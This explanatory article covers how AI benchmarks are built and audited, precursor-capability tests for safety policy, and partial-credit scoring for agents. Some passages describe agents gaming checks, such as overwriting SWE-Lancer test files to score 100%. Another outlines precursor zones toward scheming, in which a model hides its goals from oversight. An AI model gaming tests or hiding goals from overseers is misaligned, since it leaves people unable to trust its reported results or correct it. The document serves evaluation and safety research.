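# Designing AI benchmarks for precursor capabilities, open-ended tasks and disaggregated results

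## What a benchmark measures and how benchmarks are usually built

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and governments use them in regulation. Scores also influence research, because a laboratory that can measure something can work to raise its score. In most benchmarks, each task has a right answer, the score counts the tasks a system completes, and the published result is an average, though critics want to change parts of this design.

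*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes how benchmarks progressed from single tasks, such as classifying images, to broad examinations of knowledge and reasoning, and then to tests in which a system browses websites, repairs software or does professional work. Tasks still usually come with a stated objective and the necessary information within reach, and often nothing in the environment changes unless the system changes it. Barres and colleagues accept that holding such conditions constant can be essential for isolating technical skill, but it limits what benchmarks cover. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, they found only 118 (23%) whose developers claim to include any feature of work inside an organization, such as scattered information or divided authority.

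### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems from 2021, is simple enough to show how the parts fit together. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use it as a worked example. The capability to be measured is multi-step mathematical reasoning, where *capability* means what a system can do under suitable conditions. The *items*, or individual questions, are short word problems. One might give the price of a notebook and the size of a class, and ask what the teacher will pay after a discount. The scoring rule is exact match: a response earns 1 if its final number equals the stored answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the working looks like. The average is the sum of these marks divided by the number of items,

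S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

so a model that answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly scores 90%. Last comes the published claim, for instance that the model reasons well.

The 90% score alone falls well short of establishing the claim. Answering a GSM8K item also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the benchmark's creators gave their own model a calculator to reduce the effect of arithmetic errors. Models later did much worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that the original items had leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but ask for more clarity when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

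*Construct validity* is the degree to which a benchmark's score reflects the capability its makers set out to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of that capability.

Release announcements can present a benchmark score as evidence of a different ability from the one the benchmark's creators say it measures. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of release announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have presented it as a test of reasoning.

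*Performance* is what a system does on a given run, and it can fall well short of capability. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment by Phuong and colleagues, who ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and found that the highest scores came from responses the models were unlikely to produce. The models could do the tasks, but any one attempt would probably fail. If a model has a 2% chance of solving an item on each independent attempt, a single run will almost always fail, but fifty runs have about a 64% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Someone assessing a danger may care whether any of the fifty attempts succeeds, while a buyer who wants a dependable assistant cares how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

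Many newer benchmarks test *agents*, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a terminal. A model that only writes out a program is not an agent, even if the benchmark later runs the program to score it. Agents usually face *end-to-end tasks*, whole pieces of work that count as done only if the final result is right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the agent works in a prepared software environment and the benchmark then checks the outcome, for example by running tests on code the agent has repaired.

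A benchmark reaches *saturation* when top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes AI progress as outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation on an index from 0 to 1. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the estimated sampling error of that gap. A gap that is small relative to that error gives a value near 1. Of 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high saturation.

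The count of 29 depends on a technical choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of items. For a benchmark with 1,000 items and scores of 90% and 86%, this gives an index of about 0.79. Using all 1,000 items would bring the index close to zero, because chance is unlikely to produce a four-point gap on that many items. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation band. They also stress that saturation can be good news, because on a valid benchmark it may mean that systems have mastered the task.

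### Three habits and the reasons for them

Benchmark designers usually score only completed tasks. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 40.7% used exact matching alone. Measures that give partial credit had at least some use in 20.9% of the papers, including only 0.9% that used nothing else. One reason to score the end result is that a user wants a working program, and half a repair may be worth nothing. A final check also leaves the system free to take any route, whereas scoring intermediate steps requires the designer to decide in advance which steps matter and write a check for each.

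Designers also prefer answers that a machine can check. Multiple-choice questions and short numerical answers cost almost nothing to score, and two laboratories that apply the same rule to the same response will get the same mark. Bean and colleagues observe that free text is more realistic but harder and more expensive to evaluate, while multiple choice is open to gaming and rarely resembles real use. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists validated automatic evaluation as a feature of good design. Researchers who study the weaknesses of benchmarks work under the same constraint. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares 56 benchmarks, leaving out any that needed human scoring, to automate the work, and any that ran over several turns, to save computing time.

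Designers then report the result as an average in which every item counts the same. A single number makes models easy to rank, and equal weights mean the designer doesn't have to justify treating some items as more important. If the designer draws items at random from a well-defined range of tasks, the plain average also estimates the share of that range that the system can handle. Few benchmarks meet this condition. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% used any random sampling and 7.0% used it exclusively. For the rest, the average describes performance on items that the designer selected or happened to have, and it can hide where a system fails, as Ryan Burnell and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2023.

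### What audits have found

Low cost, reproducibility and easy comparison are good reasons for a simple design, but many benchmarks are hard to reproduce. Reuel and colleagues compiled 46 criteria for good practice from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. At least two reviewers assessed each of 24 benchmarks, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on every criterion, where 10 meant that the benchmark partly met it. The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design and 6.2 for implementation, which includes whether outsiders can get the code and data and rerun the test. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy script for replicating the original results, and four more had scripts for only some of the results. For 14 of the benchmarks, the developers neither ran the same model several times nor reported the uncertainty of the results, so readers could not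 tell real differences between models from noise.

MMLU, a widely quoted multiple-choice exam, received the lowest overall mark, 5.5. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, received 11.0, yet developers were publishing scores on both without mentioning the difference in quality. Reuel and colleagues weight their criteria equally while acknowledging that some matter more to quality than others, so their overall marks have the same weakness as the averages they examine. They also do not assess construct validity, because that would require experts in each field.

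Models from different developers are also often hard to compare. Baack and colleagues found that 63.2% of the highlighted benchmarks in their data appeared in only one developer's announcements.

Bean and colleagues studied the validity of language model benchmarks. From 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, they selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and 29 experts coded them. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. Just over half (53.4%) presented evidence for construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In 61.2%, the benchmark targeted a composite of several abilities, and a single score for a composite is hard to interpret unless the parts are scored too. The percentages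 are approximate because most papers had one primary reviewer, and agreement was moderate on the 46 that two people reviewed (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also stops in 2024 and misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Reading papers cannot settle whether benchmark scores behave as they should, so Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on their 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models similarly. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining improper requests), a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. A scoring format that a designer picks for convenience can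 therefore affect which model ranks highest.

Agent benchmarks pose additional problems because the check must detect success in outcomes such as an edited file or a booked flight. Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for these benchmarks. *Task validity* requires that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. *Outcome validity* requires that the check reports success exactly when the agent has succeeded. They based their Agentic Benchmark Checklist on 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, then applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

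Some flaws in benchmarks greatly inflate scores. τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service, includes airline requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these tasks, the benchmark checks only that the agent left the records unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. Flaws can also lower scores. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, changes to outside websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, and one leading agent's measured success rate on that section was 28 percentage points too low.

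Better checks can fix much of this. Zhu and colleagues used their list to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. The τ-bench case is harder to blame on careless programming. If only the final state counts, an agent that reads the fare rules and declines the request gets the same score as one that does nothing. Recording whether the agent looked up the rules would distinguish the two.

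### How benchmark design is changing

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or substantially updated tests for language models and agents between January 2022 and August 2026. The table gives the share of papers with each feature in the first eight months of 2024 and of 2026. A paper can have several features. A *model judge* is an AI model that grades another system's output.

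| Feature of the benchmark | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests agents | 9.0% | 28.3% |
| Lets the system interact and get feedback | 9.5% | 28.2% |
| Uses a fixed set of tasks or starting points | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Scores against a reference answer or metric | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| Scores by running code or checking the environment | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| Scores with a model judge | 25.8% | 40.3% |
| Scores with human judges | 9.8% | 4.7% |

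Tests of agents have roughly tripled as a share of the total, and the growth has come almost entirely from tests built on fixed task sets. The preference for automatic scoring is as strong as ever, but more tests now use models as judges. This use has spread among tests of agents and other tests alike. Of the 14.5-point rise in the share of tests using model judges, 13.95 points came from changes within the two groups and 0.56 from the growing share of agent tests. Model judges make it cheap to grade answers that have no single right form, but Wang worries that they may share the blind spots of the systems they grade.

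An AI model assigned the design labels in this study. Wang checked 100 sampled papers and confirmed that 99 belonged in the collection, but this check did not cover the labels' accuracy. The rises in agents, interaction, model judges and execution-based scoring would still appear even if 5% of each year's labels were wrong. Wang counted papers, so the figures show what researchers propose rather than which benchmarks people use. The labels also cover how each item is scored but not how those scores are combined, so the study leaves open whether equally weighted averages are becoming less common.

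Three proposals would move benchmark design further from usual practice. Designers could test *precursor capabilities*, which a system needs before it can have a more advanced capability, to track progress before any system can complete an end-to-end task. They could include *open-ended tasks*, which have many acceptable results or no best result known in advance. They could also publish *disaggregated results*, with separate scores for each item, skill, difficulty level or condition.

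## What a precursor capability is

The most explicit definition of a precursor capability comes from work on AI safety policy. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) describes "precursory capabilities" as "but for" skills, simpler skills without which a certain action is impossible. It gives the example of a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief must first be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. The thief must then be able to open locks, which takes skill with tools, precision and knowledge of how locks work.

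Pistillo and Stix took the idea from event-tree analysis, a nuclear safety method for tracing how one event can lead to another and end in an accident. They arrange precursors in zones that run from basic skills to the capability of concern. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with what its developers intended. In the earliest zone, a model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Further along, it can reason about human oversight, then hide its goals, and then hide them under strong oversight. Later skills depend on earlier ones. For instance, a model can't reason about the need to undermine oversight if it can't reason about others' ability to affect it. This arrangement is only a sketch, and they expect a full version to be a network of skills.

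If skill A is a precursor of capability B, every system that has B also has A. Failing a test for A therefore rules out B, provided that the failure means the system lacks A. Passing the test doesn't establish that the system has B, because a system can have A without B, just as a thief who can pick locks may be unable to get past the guards.

### Precursors and other early measures

Easier versions of a task, checkpoints and proxy tests can also show progress before any system completes the task. The table compares them with a precursor test when the target capability is finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a large program.

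| Measure | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor test | Working out how data moves through unfamiliar code | A separate skill that the target requires |
| Easier version | The same program, with the faulty file marked | The target itself, with less left to do |
| Checkpoint | The agent makes the program crash | An intermediate result in one attempt |
| Proxy test | A mathematics exam | Anything whose scores correlate with the target |

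Easier versions of a task can help forecast how models will do on the full task. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues showed models varying amounts of a worked solution. On the GSM8K word problems, models from one family scored near zero until their training used about 10²² computing operations. With half the solution's words visible, every model above 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored more than 7%. Van Adrichem and colleagues then fitted a single curve relating scores to model size and amount of help, and used it to forecast how larger models would do without help. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for the standard method.

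A problem given with hints resembles a precursor, because a model that can solve the problem alone can presumably solve it with help. But the hinted problem is still an easier version of the whole task, so a low score indicates how far the model is from solving the task alone, but not which skill it lacks, such as arithmetic, comprehension or planning. The hints must also come from a correct solution or a stronger model.

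A checkpoint belongs to a particular task, and designers use it mainly to award partial credit. For example, when the task is to exploit a flaw in a program, an agent that makes the program crash may have reached a checkpoint on that attempt. Another agent might exploit the flaw without causing a crash, so an agent that misses a checkpoint doesn't necessarily lack a skill.

A proxy test only has to correlate with the capability it stands in for. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, suggested in a 2025 call for proposals that skill at AI research could serve as a proxy for skill at research in biology, chemistry or weapons development. It expected AI systems to become good at AI research first, because that work gives quick feedback, needs little physical interaction and has plenty of training data. Skill at AI research isn't a precursor of skill at chemistry, because a system could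 design a chemical without being able to train a neural network. The correlation might not hold if a developer trained a model specifically for chemistry.

### Two hard cases

A skill can look necessary even when there is another way to get the same result. A thief with explosives can empty a vault without knowing anything about locks, so under the strict definition locksmithing is not a precursor. Pistillo and Stix also write that a thief with locksmithing abilities is more effective than one without them, which is a weaker claim than saying the theft is impossible without them. If either of two skills is enough, neither is necessary, and only the lack of both rules out the result.

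The same problem arises in cybersecurity. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model has to exploit a flaw in some code. A model with internet access could look up a published flaw instead of discovering one, so a model that can't discover flaws may still be able to break into systems with known ones. A designer can test every known route and claim that the capability is absent only if the model fails them all. Alternatively, the designer can narrow the target to systems with no published flaws, where discovery is necessary. Tools can also make a skill less necessary. Once GSM8K's creators gave their model a calculator, it no longer needed to do all the arithmetic itself. Any claim that a skill is necessary assumes particular tools and a particular amount of human help.

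Other skills are necessary, but every current model has them. For example, a general-purpose model would be useless for almost any attack on a computer network if it couldn't follow written instructions. This skill meets the definition of a precursor, but testing for it gives no warning because every leading model would pass. A useful precursor has to be necessary for the target capability and still missing or weak in some of the systems being tested. Models can acquire a skill quickly, so a precursor test may need replacing even though the skill is still necessary.

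### Why completed tasks give late warning

Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent independently gets each step right with probability p. If one wrong step ruins the result, the agent completes the task with probability p²⁰. This is about 1% at p = 0.80, 12% at 0.90, 36% at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99.

If an agent's success rate on each step of a 20-step task rises from 0.50 to 0.80, its chance of finishing the task rises only from about one in a million to about one in a hundred. On a benchmark of 50 such tasks, it would still have a 56% chance of scoring zero. A further rise to 0.95 per step would bring its expected score to 36%. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would see a sudden jump after a long period of no apparent progress, while a test of the skills behind the steps could have shown the earlier improvement.

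Real agents don't satisfy the independence assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error can affect the next. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do any harm, its effective success rate per step is p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.80 and r = 0.5, this rate is 0.90, which raises the chance of finishing 20 steps from 1% to 12%.

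*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests this directly by having agents attempt the same pieces of work separately and in chains. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate pieces on average. If success on each piece were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-piece chains, but it passed 72.7%. Some of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain can pass without meeting every intermediate check required of the separate pieces. *APIFlow-Bench* also attributes some of it to genuine competence, but the two effects are hard to separate.

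Errors also cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software engineering tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Clustering can raise the completion rate, because the same number of errors falls on fewer runs. If these two rates held throughout a long run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong, and the independence formula would give a 37% chance of 20 correct steps in a row, but an agent whose last step was correct would have a 54% chance (0.97²⁰).

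However, model judges found that 69.5% of runs with a first mistake never recovered. One possible cause is that a model's earlier errors remain in the text it is working from and lead to new ones, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Hard tasks may also produce more errors of every kind. Many mistakes are hard to notice in time. In computer workflows of more than 60 steps, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that mistaken decisions went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% were noticed only at the last step.

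Researchers have also tested whether failures are independent by looking at how success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure per minute of human work. If so, the task length for 80% success should be about a third of the length for 50% success. METR's ratio was between a quarter and a sixth. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

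*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why comparisons across tasks can't show whether agents repair their errors. Suppose agents get each step right with probability 0.90 on half of the tasks and 0.99 on the other half. At 20 steps their average success rate is 47%, whereas a uniform probability of 0.945 would give 32%. The agents appear to become more reliable as they go, even though they haven't repaired any errors. *APIFlow-Bench* reduces this problem by calculating its prediction separately for each model and each test environment.

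The percentages from p²⁰ are therefore poor forecasts, and completed tasks may give earlier warning than those percentages suggest. The warning still comes late if most unrepaired errors ruin the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* finds, in a model that allows for recovery, that success on long runs depends mainly on how often an agent detects and corrects its own errors. This makes error detection a plausible precursor of success on long tasks in general, and so another skill worth testing.

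### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic was central to an earlier dispute about whether larger models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper listed dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), when scores rose sharply. This raised the possibility that dangerous abilities could also appear suddenly.

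*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. An exact-match rule gives credit for an addition only if every digit is right. If a model gets each of L digits right with probability p, its accuracy is roughly p^L, which stays near zero and then climbs steeply even when p improves smoothly. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same GPT-3 outputs by counting errors, the jump became a gradual improvement. With more test items, the small models that had seemed to score zero scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

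Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and judged it incomplete, partly because sharp jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. When they instead scored the probability each model gave to the correct option, the jumps disappeared for one family of models. They acknowledged that the independence assumption was false, and they did not rule out real emergence.

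Later work found some jumps that persist when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two continuous measures on exam questions, and scores still began to rise only after the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. The statistic divides the range of scores by the typical change from one model to the next, so four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting values fell into separate clusters of success and failure, even on a continuous measure.

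*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked small models of five sizes through training, with ten random starts for each size. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped. The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with the model learning which earlier parts of the text to use. When Baherwani and colleagues copied this attention pattern into a version of the model saved just before the jump, the ability appeared early.

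These results come from small models and simple tasks, so they don't establish how often dangerous capabilities would appear so abruptly, but they help show when a precursor is useful. If a jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, a finer score on the same task is enough to reveal the progress. If the jump is real, the finer score also stays flat beforehand, and only a different skill that develops earlier can give warning. The attention patterns would be little help because a precursor has to come well before its target, and these patterns, though they seem to be necessary for the ability, appear at the same time as it.

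### Choosing which precursors to test

Almost any complex capability depends on many simpler skills, and a benchmark can cover only a few of them. Gekker and colleagues recommend starting from the decision the test is meant to inform, then identifying the threat, a specific scenario, the critical capabilities and the level at which each becomes dangerous. Their example is an official deciding whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers attack the power plants or other critical infrastructure where they work.

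Gekker and colleagues would prioritize skills that are bottlenecks for attackers, that make up the hardest part of the work, or that allow attacks on a much larger scale. The developers in the example can already program and know the infrastructure, so a test of either skill would reveal little about the added danger. They are also inside the network, so they need little help researching the target from outside. They lack the ability to move from one machine to another while running malicious code. Gekker and colleagues choose this skill, and suggest that it becomes dangerous when standard security software would probably fail to detect the attack.

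This procedure selects skills that would make a difference, but those skills are not always necessary. For example, an attacker does not need the ability to strike a thousand targets in order to strike one, so that ability counts as a precursor only if the designer defines the target capability as a large-scale attack. Gekker and colleagues offer the procedure as practitioners' advice and have not tested it experimentally.

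Cybench and LAB-Bench show how loosely people can use the idea of a precursor. Cybench consists of security puzzles in which an agent must find hidden text. Open Philanthropy describes it as measuring a precursor of catastrophic cyber capabilities, since it does not directly test whether a model can discover serious unknown flaws. LAB-Bench tests parts of biological research, such as designing protocols and interpreting figures, but not whether a model can assist with a project from beginning to end. The skills that both benchmarks test clearly overlap with the target capabilities. Calling them precursors in the strict sense would require showing that a system couldn't reach the target capabilities without them, and solving contest puzzles may not be necessary for finding flaws in real software.

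Open Philanthropy generally prefers tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of general precursors. It ranks tests of cyberattack skills above tests of general coding, and it ranks cyberattack tests that focus on the main bottlenecks higher still. Every leading model is also more likely to have the general skills already.

### Precursors in safety policies

Several AI companies have adopted frontier safety policies, which define levels of capability that would be too dangerous without extra safeguards and commit the company to act if a model reaches them. A company that discovers such a capability only when a model completes the harmful task may have no time to prepare. A precursor test could alert the company before a model has the capability. According to Pistillo and Stix, Anthropic's policy was already using this idea in 2024, listing simpler precursors of autonomous operation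 such as navigating computer systems, accumulating resources and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

Pistillo and Stix want companies to notify government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests detect a precursor, before releasing the model. The EU's AI Act gives a company up to two weeks to report a model once it has high-impact capabilities, which Pistillo and Stix consider too late. Their zones put the precursors in order but don't estimate how much time separates one from the next. An institute would need such an estimate, based on evidence that the precursor predicts the later capability, to know how urgently to respond.

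Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, goes further and proposes replacing the companies' separate thresholds with a standard list of precursors. OpenAI's 2023 policy, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which observers could reasonably interpret in different ways. They should find it easier to agree on whether a model has a narrowly defined skill. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a summary from the organization where Pistillo and Stix work, adds that a common list would make warnings from different developers consistent.

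In addition to precursor tests, Open Philanthropy wants tests on which a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. A precursor test can't provide that evidence, because a model may have the precursor but lack whatever else it would need to cause the harm. A policy that required strict measures as soon as a model showed one precursor would restrict some models that pose little danger. Precursors are better suited to triggering preparation, such as closer testing or work on safeguards.

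Pistillo acknowledges that experts may disagree about which skills lead to catastrophe, that any list would be incomplete, and that an international standard usually takes about three years. Clarifying the existing thresholds might be easier. Pistillo proposes starting with the precursors experts agree on, working through an industry body that can move faster, and expanding the list later. This deals with much of the disagreement and delay, but an incomplete list is still dangerous if companies assume that a model with none of the listed precursors is safe, because the model could reach the harmful capability by an unlisted route.

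## Scoring progress on unfinished tasks

Partial credit, unlike a precursor test, measures how much of the task itself an agent completed. To award it, a designer splits the task into checkpoints, decides how to verify each one, and chooses a formula that turns the results into a score. The same work can score 3% under one formula and 70% under another.

### From a task to a score

KNOWS is a benchmark of 110 tasks in which agents search the web and then produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a slide deck on the history of video games for seventh-graders. The task has four checkpoints: the title slide, the content slides, the images on those slides, and the summary slide. Each checkpoint consists of several yes-or-no checks, such as whether the title is large, bold and dark orange. The task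 has 22 checks in total, close to the benchmark's average of 24.6.

An evaluation program then examines the finished file. It can read a title's color or an image's position directly, but uses a model judge to decide whether a picture suits the topic. To build the program, a person first completes the task by hand. An AI coding tool drafts the checks, and people correct the draft until the handmade file passes all of them. Gill and colleagues found that the drafts always contained mistakes or left something out. Each task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work, including this debugging. On a sample of 100 checks, the finished programs agreed with an expert 82% of the time.

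Suppose a task has n checkpoints, checkpoint j has Sⱼ checks, and the agent passes kⱼ of those checks. The table shows the scores that the four KNOWS formulas give an imaginary agent that passes 6 of 6 checks on the title slide, 2 of 8 on the content slides, 3 of 4 on the images and 4 of 4 on the summary.

| Measure | Formula for one task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 1 if kⱼ = Sⱼ for every checkpoint, otherwise 0 | 0% |
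| Checkpoints fully passed | (number of checkpoints with kⱼ = Sⱼ) / n | 50% |
| Average fraction per checkpoint | (k₁/S₁ + … + kₙ/Sₙ) / n | 75% |
| Fraction of all checks | (k₁ + … + kₙ) / (S₁ + … + Sₙ) | 68% |

The average fraction per checkpoint gives each checkpoint a quarter of the weight, however many checks it contains. The fraction of all checks gives the content slides 8/22 of the weight, or 36%, so the agent's poor work there lowers its score more.

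The best agent that Gill and colleagues tested was Perplexity's Comet browser running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It fully completed 2.7% of the tasks and fully passed 35.4% of checkpoints, but its average fraction per checkpoint was 70.0%. The choice of formula can also change a ranking. GPT-5.5, given text descriptions of web pages, fully passed 20.6% of checkpoints, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.7, which was given screenshots as well. But Opus 4.7 had a slightly higher average fraction per checkpoint, at 42.5% against 41.9%.

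Designers can also weight some parts of a task more heavily. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, divide each task into three to six subtasks and calculate

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where xᵢ is 1 if the agent completes subtask i correctly and 0 otherwise, and the weights add up to 1. One task is to repair a program that sends too many queries to a database. Finding the cause earns 0.25, reducing the queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the supplied tests 0.20. An agent that finds the cause and reduces the queries, but damages the data and so fails the tests, scores 0.60 for a repair that nobody could use.

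A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a rubric tree arranges them in levels, with broad requirements at the top and concrete checks at the bottom. Each criterion above the bottom level gets its score from those directly below it. The designer marks a criterion such as intact data as *critical* if meaningful progress depends on it, and one such as consistent formatting as *non-critical* if it is desirable but secondary.

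Mind2Web 2, a benchmark of web research tasks, combines these scores strictly. If any critical criterion scores 0, the criterion above it also scores 0. If the agent meets all the critical criteria, the score is the average of the non-critical ones. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, found this too harsh for their 120 PowerPoint tasks. An agent that added a required circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place would get nothing. They use a different rule,

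score = max(0, c − 0.3 × (1 − m)),

where c is the average score on the critical criteria and m the average on the non-critical ones. If all the criteria are of one kind, the score is their plain average.

| Critical criteria met | Average on non-critical criteria | Mind2Web 2 rule | PPT-Eval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 50% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 of 4 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

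PPT-Eval's rule gives more credit both to attempts that miss a core requirement and to complete but untidy work. It still gives none to an agent that tidies the slides without starting on the task. To test the rubrics, Gandhi and colleagues had their annotators make PowerPoint files at four levels of completion for 30 tasks. The rubric scores largely matched the order of the intended levels, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. People outside the project might value the unfinished files differently.

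### OSWorld 2.0

The original OSWorld computer-use benchmark marked its short tasks as pass or fail. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, introduces a successor with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by following a guide, matching receipts to bank charges and finding an employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain.

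Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have 27.25 checkpoints on average. When the agent stops, the benchmark compares the final state of the files, accounts and websites with every checkpoint. The order of the agent's actions doesn't matter, and the agent can reach the same result by clicking through a form or by writing code. Most checks inspect the final state directly, but model judges answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email is appropriate, instead of giving an overall grade. Their verdicts account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any task.

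Two people complete each task to confirm that the instructions are sufficient and the checkpoints have balanced weights. The developers also run leading agents on the tasks to find scoring errors. An agent may get undeserved credit when a check is too narrow. For example, if a check covers only the places along a route, an agent could pass by giving driving directions to a user who wanted to walk. A check may also reject good work because of a harmless difference in formatting.

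The table shows results on the June 2026 version. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that a completed task scores 100%. The partial score is then the completion rate plus the product of the share of unfinished tasks and their average score.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
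| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

The top three models could take several actions at a time, while the others took one, so comparisons between the two groups are rough. Even so, partial scores distinguish Sonnet 4.6 from MiniMax M3 much more clearly than completion rates do. Sonnet 4.6 completed only about four more tasks, but its partial score was almost twice as high. Completion rates are least informative on the longest tasks. No model that XLANG Lab plotted completed a task that takes people more than 163 minutes, although partial scores on long tasks remained high.

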